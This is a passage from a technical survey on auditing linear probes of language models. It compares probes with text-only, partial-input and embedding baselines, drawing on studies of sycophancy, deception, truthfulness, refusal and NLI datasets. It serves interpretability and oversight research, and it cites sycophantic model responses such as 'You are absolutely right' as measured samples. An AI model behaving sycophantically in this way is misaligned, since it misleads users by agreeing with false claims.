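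They conclude that access to the tokens alone is probably insufficient, but another of their experiments suggests a narrower reading. They passed one model's reasoning through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. This probe predicted the first model's labels about as well as a probe on the first model did. The second model had received only the text, so the text contained the information, even if simple classifiers couldn't extract it.

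### Text baselines in recent probing studies

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied whether two models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave in when a user insisted on a false claim or a strong opinion. Each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic responses, and conversations had the same average length in both classes. The text baseline was a logistic regression on the response's TF-IDF features.

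Kazei probed Qwen3-1.7B's activations before it produced the first word of each answer. Some of his baselines included the metadata described earlier.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They probed for the decision before and after the model wrote out its reasoning, and also tested a version fine-tuned to decide immediately.

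| Study and metric | What the probe predicts | Baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baez and colleagues, AUROC | Giving in on facts, Gemma | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | Giving in on opinions, Gemma | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| | Giving in on facts, Llama | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | Giving in on opinions, Llama | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Kazei, accuracy | Correct answer | 0.800 | 0.824 |
| | Correct answer, obscure questions only | 0.830 | 0.805 |
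| | Refusal or wrong answer | 0.820 | 0.894 |
| Mendi and Bent, AUROC | Decision, before reasoning | 0.631 | 0.664 |
| | Decision, after reasoning | 0.631 | 0.976 |
| | Immediate decision, fine-tuned version | 0.621 | 0.997 |

The sycophancy baselines score 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes in AUROC. Each test set had about 100 texts, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 at an AUROC of 0.9. Averaging over five random splits reduces this somewhat, but the smallest gaps could still be noise.

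The published examples suggest why the Gemma baseline did so well. Both sycophantic responses contain "You are absolutely right" or "You're right", while both non-sycophantic ones begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." Telling users they are right is part of sycophancy, so that phrase isn't simply a confound. The non-sycophantic opening looks more like a quirk of Gemma's phrasing, since a response could firmly repeat the correction without it.

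The same phrases could affect the study's main result. Baez and colleagues trained probes on facts and tested them on opinions, and vice versa. Gemma's probes still reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.87, while Llama's fell to 0.61 and 0.70. The researchers infer that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy similarly and Llama doesn't. But if Gemma uses the same stock phrases in both datasets, a TF-IDF classifier trained on one would also work on the other. Testing this would take seconds and show how much of the transfer the wording can explain.

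The researchers also read the gap for Llama as evidence that its activations contain information beyond the text. This is too strong, because a model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text. The gap shows only that the probe extracted information that the word counter missed. Some of that information may have come from earlier in the conversation, which could affect the activations but was not part of the baseline's input.

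Kazei counted a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beat the strongest of four text-based baselines by more than the variation between folds. The probe for correct answers gained little over the baseline (2.4 percentage points), but the probe that separated refusals from wrong answers passed with a margin of 7.4 points.

On the 153 obscure questions, his probe was 80.5% accurate, compared with 75.2% for TF-IDF and 83.0% for a classifier trained on the eight surface statistics. With so few questions, the probe's difference from either baseline is not reliable, but a comparison with TF-IDF alone would have made the probe look clearly better than classifiers trained on the text.

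The rule slightly favours the probe because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers but only the best of four baselines. When he shuffled the labels, he found that margins of about one point weren't evidence of anything. The results also depend on the model. On questions from another dataset, PopQA, the average margin for correct answers was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B but 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The labels record each model's own successes and failures, so a text baseline trained for one model can't be used for another.

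### Giving the baseline the same text

Mendi and Bent's results show why the baseline needs all the text that precedes the probe's read-out position. Many of their examples in which the right choice was silence came from ordinary dialogue, while those that called for speaking came from specially constructed scenarios. To remove this source confound, they restricted the comparison to similar kinds of conversations. In that comparison, the probe had hardly any advantage over the baseline before the model reasoned (0.664 against 0.631, with a spread of 0.03 to 0.05).

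After the model reasoned, the probe reached 0.976, but the baseline still used only the original conversation. By then the model had written an explanation that might have ended with a statement such as "so I should stay silent", and a word counter trained on that explanation might also have scored close to 0.976. The timing fits this possibility, since the probe stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning and improved only at the end. Mendi and Bent similarly warn that their probes for the model's stated reasons may only recover the explanation the model has just written.

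The fine-tuned version gives a fairer comparison because it writes no reasoning, so the probe and the baseline have the same text. The probe still scores 0.997 to the baseline's 0.621. One would expect this because the model computes its next token, which is the decision, from activations at that position.

### Giving the baseline the same labels

A word counter may need more labelled examples than a probe trained on the same text. Suppose the training set contains harmful prompts about bombs and the test set contains one about grenades. The word counter has no weight for "grenade". A language model has already learned that grenades resemble bombs, so a probe may classify the prompt correctly even if it has only learned to associate weapon words with harm. With few training examples, a large gap between the two classifiers might therefore reflect only what the language model had already learned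 about word meanings.

Training both classifiers on 100, 200, 400 and 800 texts can show whether the baseline needs more training data. If the baseline's score is still rising at 800, the vocabulary predicts the label better than that score suggests.

Comparisons are less fair when the methods use different labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B that reached AUROCs of 0.976 for toxicity and 0.974 for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training). They then transferred the probes to other models by aligning the models' activations on unlabelled texts. For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes matched or beat new probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model.

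The transfer needed no labels for the target model, but it relied on the labels used to train the original probes. A text classifier trained on those labels would be a better comparison. Toxicity in these datasets is a property of the text, so the classifier would give a text the same score whichever model processed it, without any alignment. The researchers list lexical baselines among the experiments that mark the limits of their claims.

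They also transferred the probes to a network with random weights, where AUROC fell to 0.580 for toxicity and 0.522 for jailbreaking. This shows that the method needs a trained target model, but it doesn't rule out vocabulary as the cue. The activations came from the last token, and a random network may fail to carry information about earlier words to that token, whereas a word counter has direct access to every word.

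In one comparison, Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge which reasoning steps were necessary, and its accuracy was at most 60%. The other methods were trained on labelled steps, but Gemini had only a prompt, so it may have done poorly because it didn't know exactly how the researchers defined necessity. Their other classifiers were better matched, with the same small neural network used for TF-IDF, embeddings and activations. But a network that suits activations may overfit thousands of sparse word counts, so it would be useful to add a tuned logistic regression on the TF-IDF features.

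### Equal scores from different cues

A text baseline and a probe can have the same accuracy but disagree on many texts, so equal accuracy doesn't show that the probe is only counting words. Suppose both have 90% accuracy on 1,000 test texts, so each makes 100 errors. If they misclassify the same 100 texts, they agree on all 1,000, but if they have no errors in common, they agree on only 800. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 820.

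The probe's accuracy on the texts that the baseline misclassifies is worth checking separately. If the baseline misclassifies 100 texts and the probe gets 85 of them right, the probe must be using something that the baseline isn't. If the probe gets only five right, the two probably rely on the same or closely related cues.

Even complete agreement between a probe and a text classifier wouldn't prove that they use the same cues. If every harmful prompt in a dataset contains "bomb" and no benign prompt does, a probe that detects harm and a classifier that looks for "bomb" will give identical answers. Under Kazei's rule, the probe wouldn't count as evidence, but this flag, like any other, doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

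A probe that beats the baseline by 0.08 may still depend on vocabulary for most of its correct answers and use the concept only for the rest. To separate the effects of vocabulary and concept, the researcher needs texts in which the two suggest different labels, such as a question about who invented the atomic bomb.

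## Partial-input baselines

A text baseline's score can reflect the concept as well as the confounds, because the text contains both. A partial-input baseline reduces this ambiguity. It is a classifier that receives only one part of each example, chosen because that part shouldn't be enough to determine the label. If the classifier still beats chance, that part probably contains cues to the label that were introduced when people built the dataset.

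### Hypothesis-only classifiers

The best-known partial-input baselines come from natural language inference, where each label (entailment, contradiction or neutral) describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise. In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, Tsuchiya (2018) gives the example of the premise "Two boys are swimming in the pool", which entails "Two children are swimming in the pool", contradicts "Two women are swimming in the pool", and neither entails nor contradicts "Two girls are playing basketball". Someone who sees only the hypothesis can't tell which label is correct. Since the three labels are about equally common in SNLI, a hypothesis-only classifier should be right about a third of the time.

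Three papers tested this in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network that reads the hypothesis in both directions. Tsuchiya used naive Bayes on single words.

| Accuracy (%) | Always the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues | Tsuchiya |
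|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 63.3 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | – |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 | – |
| SICK | 56.7 | – | 56.9 | 56.7 |

On SNLI, naive Bayes comes within six points of the neural network, so single words probably carry most of the signal. Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers may have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

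SICK looks clean by comparison. Its sentences come from the same collection of photo captions as SNLI's, but its builders derived them with hand-crafted rules, and Tsuchiya suggests that this explains the difference. (The paper's null hypothesis is the reverse of the usual one, so "not rejected" there means that the test found a bias.)

The SICK result is weaker evidence than it seems, though. More than half of the pairs are neutral, and naive Bayes, trained on only 4,500 pairs, labelled 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs neutral. A weak cue can make entailment more likely without making it more likely than neutral. Such a cue wouldn't change accuracy, but AUROC could have detected it. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Lai and Hockenmaier, in which features such as negation were highly predictive of SICK's labels.

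Poliak and colleagues' classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. One of the six was FrameNet Plus, where the hypothesis is the premise with a word replaced, and a bad replacement makes the label "not entailed". Bad replacements often produce ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of the classifier's correct predictions, 88% of the hypotheses labelled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled "not entailed". The dataset had few frequent words that gave away the label, so a word-by-word test might have missed this cue.

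In the other dataset, Semantic Proto-Roles, the hypotheses are statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". The hypothesis-only classifier reached 86.6%, above the best published result for a model that also saw the premise (80.6%). But it's common knowledge that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues don't consider using such knowledge strictly wrong, although they want researchers to know which examples need the premise. Bad grammar and knowledge of the world can both raise the score, so someone has to read the examples that the classifier gets right to tell them apart.

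*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict labels from hypotheses alone even when language models, rather than crowd workers, wrote them. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' hypotheses contain some of the same cues. A probing dataset may therefore contain the same cue throughout even if its examples come from two generators.

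### Choosing the classifier

To run a partial-input baseline, a researcher chooses a part of the input, removes everything else from both the training and test examples, trains a classifier from scratch, and tests it (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*).

It is important to train a partial-input baseline from scratch rather than mask part of a trained model's input. Tsuchiya also took two neural networks that used both sentences and replaced every word of the premise with an "unknown word" symbol. Their accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.1% and from 81.4% to 48.6%. These lower accuracies measure how well those networks do without a premise, but they understate how much the hypotheses reveal, since naive Bayes trained directly on the hypotheses reached 63.3%.

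The concern that sentence embeddings may represent the concept itself mostly doesn't apply when the input lacks a part needed to determine the label. Even a perfect reader should perform at chance when given only SNLI's hypotheses, so if a powerful classifier does better, that is useful evidence of a confound.

A weak classifier, on the other hand, can be falsely reassuring. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested checks whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In one example, the premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs" or "people". The hypothesis repeats everything in the premise except the pronoun, so a person could usually label it without the premise. The researchers noted that this should favour a hypothesis-only classifier as much as possible, but theirs was right only 49.95% of the time. It had about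 3,400 examples and couldn't do the reasoning, though a current language model probably could.

### The system prompt alone

Examples in a probing dataset often have several parts, such as a system prompt, a question and an answer. The auditor can train a separate classifier on each part, using the same grouped folds and permutation test as the other checks.

If all examples share one system prompt, it can't predict the label. But if the harmful conversations come from a red-teaming exercise and the benign ones from a customer-service bot, the system prompts identify the source and therefore the label. Because they come first in the context, they can also affect the activations at every later token. If a classifier trained only on the system prompts scores above chance, a probe could succeed by detecting the setting, without using the content of the conversation.

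The score is legitimate if the probe is meant to detect the instruction itself, for example whether an operator has told the model to answer in French. It is harder to justify if the label is meant to describe the model's behaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which trains deception probes, pairs every statement with both an honest and a dishonest system prompt, so the response alone gives exactly 50% and the system prompt alone gives 100%.

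### The question without the answer

A dataset for truth probes usually pairs each question with both a true and a false answer, so a classifier that sees only the question should score at chance. If it doesn't, the researcher has probably dropped some answers or taken the true and false ones from different sets of questions.

The question is more informative when the label records whether a model answered correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) embedded questions with sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on the embeddings to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets. The classifier received no activations from LLaMA, so it had to rely on properties of the questions.

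The researchers identify three such properties:

- Subject: LLaMA answered almost everything correctly in some domains of the ParaRel dataset and almost nothing in others.
- Question type: a question with two options gives even a guessing model a 50% chance.
- Incomplete answer keys: if "physics" is the only accepted field for Daniel Bernoulli, "mathematics" counts as a hallucination, and a classifier can learn which kinds of questions have this fault.

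For ParaRel, Seo and colleagues then split the data so that no domain appeared in both training and test sets. The question-only AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.576, and the AUROC of a small neural network trained on LLaMA's activations fell from 0.888 to 0.703. Much of the original score therefore depended on the domain, as the question-only baseline had indicated. The network's lead of 0.127 on the new split suggests that the activations also contained information that the question embeddings lacked. Some of that information could still be about question difficulty, which a model of LLaMA's size may represent better than sBERT does.

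A probe can legitimately use question difficulty if its purpose is to predict errors. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model had produced any answer. The model had read only the question at that point, so a question-only classifier is a full text baseline here. Their probes, trained on trivia, also predicted success on other knowledge datasets and outperformed baselines that had no access to the activations. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect more than the quirks of one dataset, which is probably right. But questions about obscure subjects are hard in every dataset, so the transfer alone doesn't show that the model assesses its own knowledge.

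Sometimes the question determines the label by definition. The SelfAware dataset, which is supposed to measure whether models know what they don't know, labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model. Seo and colleagues object that this label gives no information about what any particular model knows. A question-only classifier's high score on such data shows that the label doesn't measure what its name suggests, not that the texts are flawed.

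When the model reasons before the probe reads its activations, the corresponding test uses only the original problem. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes such a control, trained on character sequences from the scenario, not the model's reasoning. It measures how far the scenario already determines the label. As with Mendi and Bent's probes, a fair comparison with later activations also needs a baseline trained on the reasoning.

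### The answer without the question

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, shows how hard it is to write wrong answers that look like right ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the benchmark's multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that they chose the incorrect answers by hand and kept them similar to the correct ones in format and length where possible.

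*Judging by the Cover* (2026) audited the two-answer version with a logistic regression on six surface features: whether the answer opened with a negation, the number of negations, the amount of hedging, the word count, the average token length and the variety of vocabulary. It used grouped folds and shuffled labels within groups for the permutation test. According to the paper, the classifier identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy (AUROC 0.715), mostly because 25% of the true answers opened with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, the same features reached an AUROC of 0.973 because of answer length.

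The negation is a clear example of a residual confound, since it survived a repair that targeted format and length. This makes sense, because the right answer to a question that assumes a misconception is often "No". A probe that relies on negation may do well on other questions about misconceptions, but it will fail where the true answer is a plain assertion. *Judging by the Cover* tested this with 131 new questions whose false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA was right 26.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

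A classifier that sees only the answer should score at chance when the answer is neither true nor false without its question, as with "Yes" or "Paris". If it scores above chance on such answers, the dataset has a flaw. But "The Earth orbits the Sun" is true by itself, so a language model fine-tuned on such answers could score highly by using facts about astronomy. For complete statements, a classifier given only a few surface features is a better test, because those features can't represent whether a statement is true.

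### The final token alone

Many probes read the activations at the last token, so a useful baseline is to predict the label from that token alone. This requires no model, only a table of final tokens against labels. Suppose a dataset has 500 yes-or-no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and "Yes" is correct for 70% of them. Then 70% of the texts ending in "Yes" are true, compared with 30% of those ending in "No", so the final token alone has an AUROC of 0.70.

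A probe at this position could reach the same score by detecting which word is there, without connecting the answer to the question. Choosing questions so that "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often fixes this. A fixed closing phrase also removes the cue from the final token, but the answer a few tokens earlier can still affect that token's activations.

A high score is legitimate when the label is a property of the token itself, such as its part of speech. It is also expected when the label is the model's own one-word decision and the probe reads the activations after that word. Showing that the model had decided in advance requires a probe at an earlier position.

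*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* avoids a related problem by discarding the last five tokens of each response. The researchers wanted the probe to stop at "The blue whale is the ...", before the statement became true or false, so that it would have to detect the model's intent. This only works if the decisive word is among the last five tokens. Training a text classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the truncated responses could check this.

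### Patterns that need both parts

A dataset can still contain confounds when classifiers trained on each part of the input alone score poorly. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding artificial patterns to SNLI. They first made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then appeared with all three labels, so no hypothesis-only classifier could beat chance, even though the premise stated the label. A premise-only classifier would easily detect this pattern, so they also built a version that neither baseline could detect. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and only the two together revealed the label.

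| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so a single code word doesn't predict the label, but any pair of code words determines it. This is a three-valued analogue of the exclusive-or between source and format described earlier. A model that sees both sentences could learn the table and reach 100% accuracy without understanding either sentence.

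To find out whether real data contain such patterns, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI's hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%. For example, given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera", the model correctly chose contradiction, because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. The researchers describe the gain as solving 15% of the "hard" examples, those the hypothesis-only model got wrong. But 15% is the net gain (4.5 of the 29.9 missing percentage points), so the second model may have solved more of the hard examples and got wrong some that the first model got right.

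In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models would predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Of the MultiNLI training examples where this happens, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not. A hypothesis-only classifier can't use this rule because its input doesn't include the premise.

The HANS test set contains 30,000 examples in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. In half of them, the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". Its designers avoided absurd sentences such as "The book read the student", which a model could reject from the hypothesis alone.

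McCoy et al. (2019) tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, on the HANS dataset. All four almost always recognised entailment, but when the hypothesis didn't follow from the premise, they were mostly less than 10% accurate, where chance is 50%. Among these non-entailment examples, BERT was right about 39% of those whose premise joined two people with "and", but none of those whose hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem, so the models' design was probably not its only cause.

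The 2,419 examples that satisfy the rule's condition make up less than 1% of MultiNLI. An audit that ranked cues by how many examples they affect would have put this one near the bottom. Partial overlap may also have predicted entailment in many other examples, and a model could have learned the rule from those.

Gururangan and colleagues had already reported a similar imbalance in SNLI, where the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs and 0.2% of the others. An auditor can detect this imbalance by adding a column to the metadata table for the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. For question–answer data, the same column would show whether true answers repeat more words from the question than false ones. Other columns could compare the two parts' lengths, languages or sources.

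In yes-or-no data, truth depends on the combination of question and answer. Suppose "Is Bokaro in India?" and "Is Bokaro in Peru?" each appear with both "Yes" and "No". Half the examples with each question are then labeled true, as are half the examples with each answer, so neither part alone predicts the label. This design can't rule out other patterns that also depend on the combination, and a classifier generally needs both parts to detect them.

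Filtering a dataset until a partial-input baseline fails can make the baseline's low score nearly meaningless. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose builders selected wrong answers that a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers could not tell from the right ones. BERT, which was much stronger and used the full input, then solved it easily. An auditor who uses one baseline to remove examples needs to test the filtered dataset with a different classifier.

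### Whether models use the missing part

A high baseline can also make people too pessimistic. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. Three models that saw both sentences were 92% to 93% accurate on the first group and 69% to 73% accurate on the second. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But accuracy on the second group was still about twice chance, and those examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguous labels.

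Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the models more directly by editing only the premise. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on SNLI's hypotheses (70% accuracy) and another on both sentences (91%). Then they took examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise by hand to change the label. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would predict the same label before and after the edit.

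RoBERTa labeled 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples correctly on average. It labeled 75% correctly on 300 more from a related task, in which a model judges whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A word-counting model that also saw the full input scored only 16% and 24%, so the edits hadn't simply introduced new words that gave away the label. RoBERTa was only 42% accurate on examples changed from neutral to entailment. With 50 such examples the standard error is 7 points, but 42% is still far below its accuracy on the other changes.

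These results are compatible with the failures on HANS. A model that checks for shared words is using the premise, because it needs the premise to find the overlap, but it is using it badly. The edited examples show that RoBERTa often responds to a change in context, but they don't show that it applies the right rule when it does.

Linear probes may also behave differently from RoBERTa, which could adjust all its weights on SNLI's full training set. A probe trained on a few hundred texts can only combine features the language model has already computed. The editing test still works for probes. The researcher keeps the answer fixed, changes the question so that the label flips, and counts how often the probe's prediction flips too. A probe that relies on the answer's style would rarely change its prediction.

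### Interpreting high and low scores

A high partial-input score justifies comparing probes with a reference point above 0.5. If the answers alone give an AUROC of 0.72, a probe at 0.75 provides almost no evidence that the activations connect answers to questions. A probe at 0.95 clearly uses information that the baseline missed, but this might be word overlap or a stylistic cue. Srikanth and Rudinger treat a high baseline as a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, not as proof that it does. The same caution applies to probes, at least until someone tests them on edited questions.

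A low score shows only that one classifier found nothing in one part of the input with the examples available. An answer-only AUROC of 0.52 on a test set of 200 texts has a standard error of about 0.04, so the true value could easily be 0.58. The conclusion is stronger if a more powerful classifier also fails, and if the researcher has tested the other parts of the input.

When there is no one obvious baseline, Garg recommends a nested sequence in which each baseline includes the inputs of the one before. For question–answer data, the first baseline could use only the answer's length, and later ones could add the full answer, then the question's type, and finally the question's last noun. If the score jumps when the last noun is added, the dataset has the kind of pattern that Feng and colleagues found in SNLI, and separate tests of the question and the answer might both have missed it.

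## Probes on the input layer

An input-layer probe is trained on token embeddings, the vectors that the language model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Unlike a partial-input baseline, which leaves out part of the text, the probe receives the whole text but uses almost none of the model's processing. If it predicts the label, then word choice alone is enough to predict the label, and a probe on a deeper layer may also be relying only on word choice.

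### What a token embedding contains

A language model stores one vector for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors form the embedding table, which in Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. To process a text, the model first looks up the row for each token. The row for "kill" is the same in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", because no information has passed between the tokens yet.

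Training adjusts the model's input vectors, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. An input-layer probe can therefore generalise from "bomb" to "grenade", which a word counter can't do.

The probe needs only the tokenizer and the embedding table, which is about 1 GB for Llama-3.1-8B. This test can be part of the audit because it doesn't require running the model.

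### Averaging all the embeddings or taking the last one

Suppose token v makes up a share f_v of a text's tokens and has the embedding e_v. The average embedding of the text is Σ f_v e_v, and a linear probe gives it the score

w · (Σ f_v e_v) + b = Σ f_v (w · e_v) + b.

A linear probe on the input layer is a word-count classifier in which token v has the weight w · e_v, where w is the probe's weight vector and e_v is the token's embedding. An ordinary word-count classifier has a separate parameter for each token. The probe has only 4,096 parameters to set 128,000 token weights, so tokens with similar embeddings get similar weights.

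Reordering the tokens doesn't change their average embedding. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested how much information is lost when each sentence's word vectors are pooled without regard to order. A classifier was 87.5% accurate at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, but only 50.0% accurate, which is chance, at detecting whether two adjacent words had been switched. An average embedding would likewise miss that "not bad" is positive and "not good" is negative.

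*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how close the two kinds of baseline can be. The task was to sort descriptions into ten emotions, so chance was 10%. A probe on the embeddings was 54.5% accurate, a TF-IDF classifier 54.6%, and the best probe on layer 11 63.6%. Whether nine points is a big improvement depends on the headroom, the gap between what simple inputs achieve and the best attainable score.

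Reading only the last token, as many probes do, is a mistake at the input layer because that token's embedding identifies only the token itself. In a chat-formatted dataset, the prompts usually all end with the same marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the last embedding is identical for all texts and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A researcher who reuses the code for layer 20 on the embeddings would get this result even if every harmful prompt contained "bomb" and no benign prompt did. Averaging the last eight tokens, as Tsatsos did at deeper layers, would still leave out most of a long prompt.

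It is best to average over all the tokens of the text and exclude the template. The template's fixed tokens would make up a smaller share of the average when the text is longer, so including them would add a length cue.

### The embedding table and the first block

The first transformer block's attention step passes information between tokens, so the block's output at the last token can already depend on every earlier token and is not an input-layer representation. In the widely used Hugging Face Transformers library, hidden state 0 is the embeddings and hidden state 1 is the first block's output. A probe on "layer 1" could be using either one. Wang and colleagues found that their harmful-prompt probes did about equally well at every depth they tried, but their description of the earliest depth, "the first layer (after embedding)", is also ambiguous.

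A simple check is to compare the last vectors of two different prompts that have the same number of tokens and end with the same token. If the vectors are identical, they come from the embedding table. The prompts need equal lengths because some older models, such as GPT-2, add a vector for each token's position.

### An authorship study with four baselines

Laubrock's study of human-written and AI-generated German texts used an input-layer probe alongside three text baselines, which were logistic regressions on words and word pairs, on sequences of two to four characters, and on 14 surface statistics. The main probes read the last position of the prompt at a layer two thirds of the way through each model.

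On the short chat messages, the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.93) and the average embedding had 0.85, after conversion from sensitivity scores. The deep probes had a median of 0.83 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 across models. On the newspaper articles and textbook summaries, the word-count classifier scored at least 0.99. Two thirds of the network's layers therefore added little or nothing that helped a linear probe with this task.

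Style is much of what distinguishes one author from another, so wording isn't simply a confound here. But the useful cues differed between collections. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper articles and tested them on the chats, the median AUROC for the Gemma 3 models was about 0.37, so the probes tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Probes trained on the chats transferred weakly to the articles, with median AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.73. He concludes that properties typical of AI texts in one collection can be typical of human texts in another.

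The models also made little use of the information the probes found. When Laubrock asked them directly who wrote a text, many of their answers ranked the texts at close to chance level, and some clearly below it.

### Encoders with random weights

An average of token embeddings contains no word order, so a probe on a deeper layer could outperform a probe on that average just because the model has combined neighbouring tokens. A network with random weights also combines tokens but has learned nothing about language, so probing it shows how accurate a probe can be from combining tokens alone.

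Zhang and Bowman (2018) used this control in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They probed LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, for part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb. They compared the probes with a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

| Accuracy (%) | All labelled data | 1% of the data |
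|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Untrained embeddings | 90.2 | 79.1 |
| Trained embeddings | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7 | 74.5 |
| Trained language model, best layer | 96.9 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM was only about three points behind the trained language model. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier had memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. This would explain why accuracy fell so far with 1% of the data, when most combinations in the test set were new. They also trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and these did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones.

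The embedding rows matter more when the probing dataset is small. With few labels, trained embeddings did about ten points better than random vectors, because the classifier could generalise from one word to similar words. The two did equally well when labels were plentiful, since the classifier only had to learn each word's usual tag.

Wieting and Kiela kept trained word embeddings and randomised only the network that combined them. Across ten tasks, their best random encoders averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on labelled inference data. They averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train, although SkipThought used older word embeddings. Training helped more when word order mattered. The best random encoder detected switched words with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for SkipThought.

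They also warn against comparing vectors of different sizes. Randomly projecting word embeddings from 300 to 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy at classifying questions from 81.5% to 88.8% without adding information. In most language models, embeddings and hidden states have the same size, so an input-layer probe avoids this problem. A random network is a stronger baseline if the probe averages over all tokens than if it reads only the last one, as Lee and Kondor's did.

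### Control tasks measure memorisation

A probe with enough capacity can memorise a label for every word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

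A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model, was 97.2% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on real tags but 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected accuracy on real tags.

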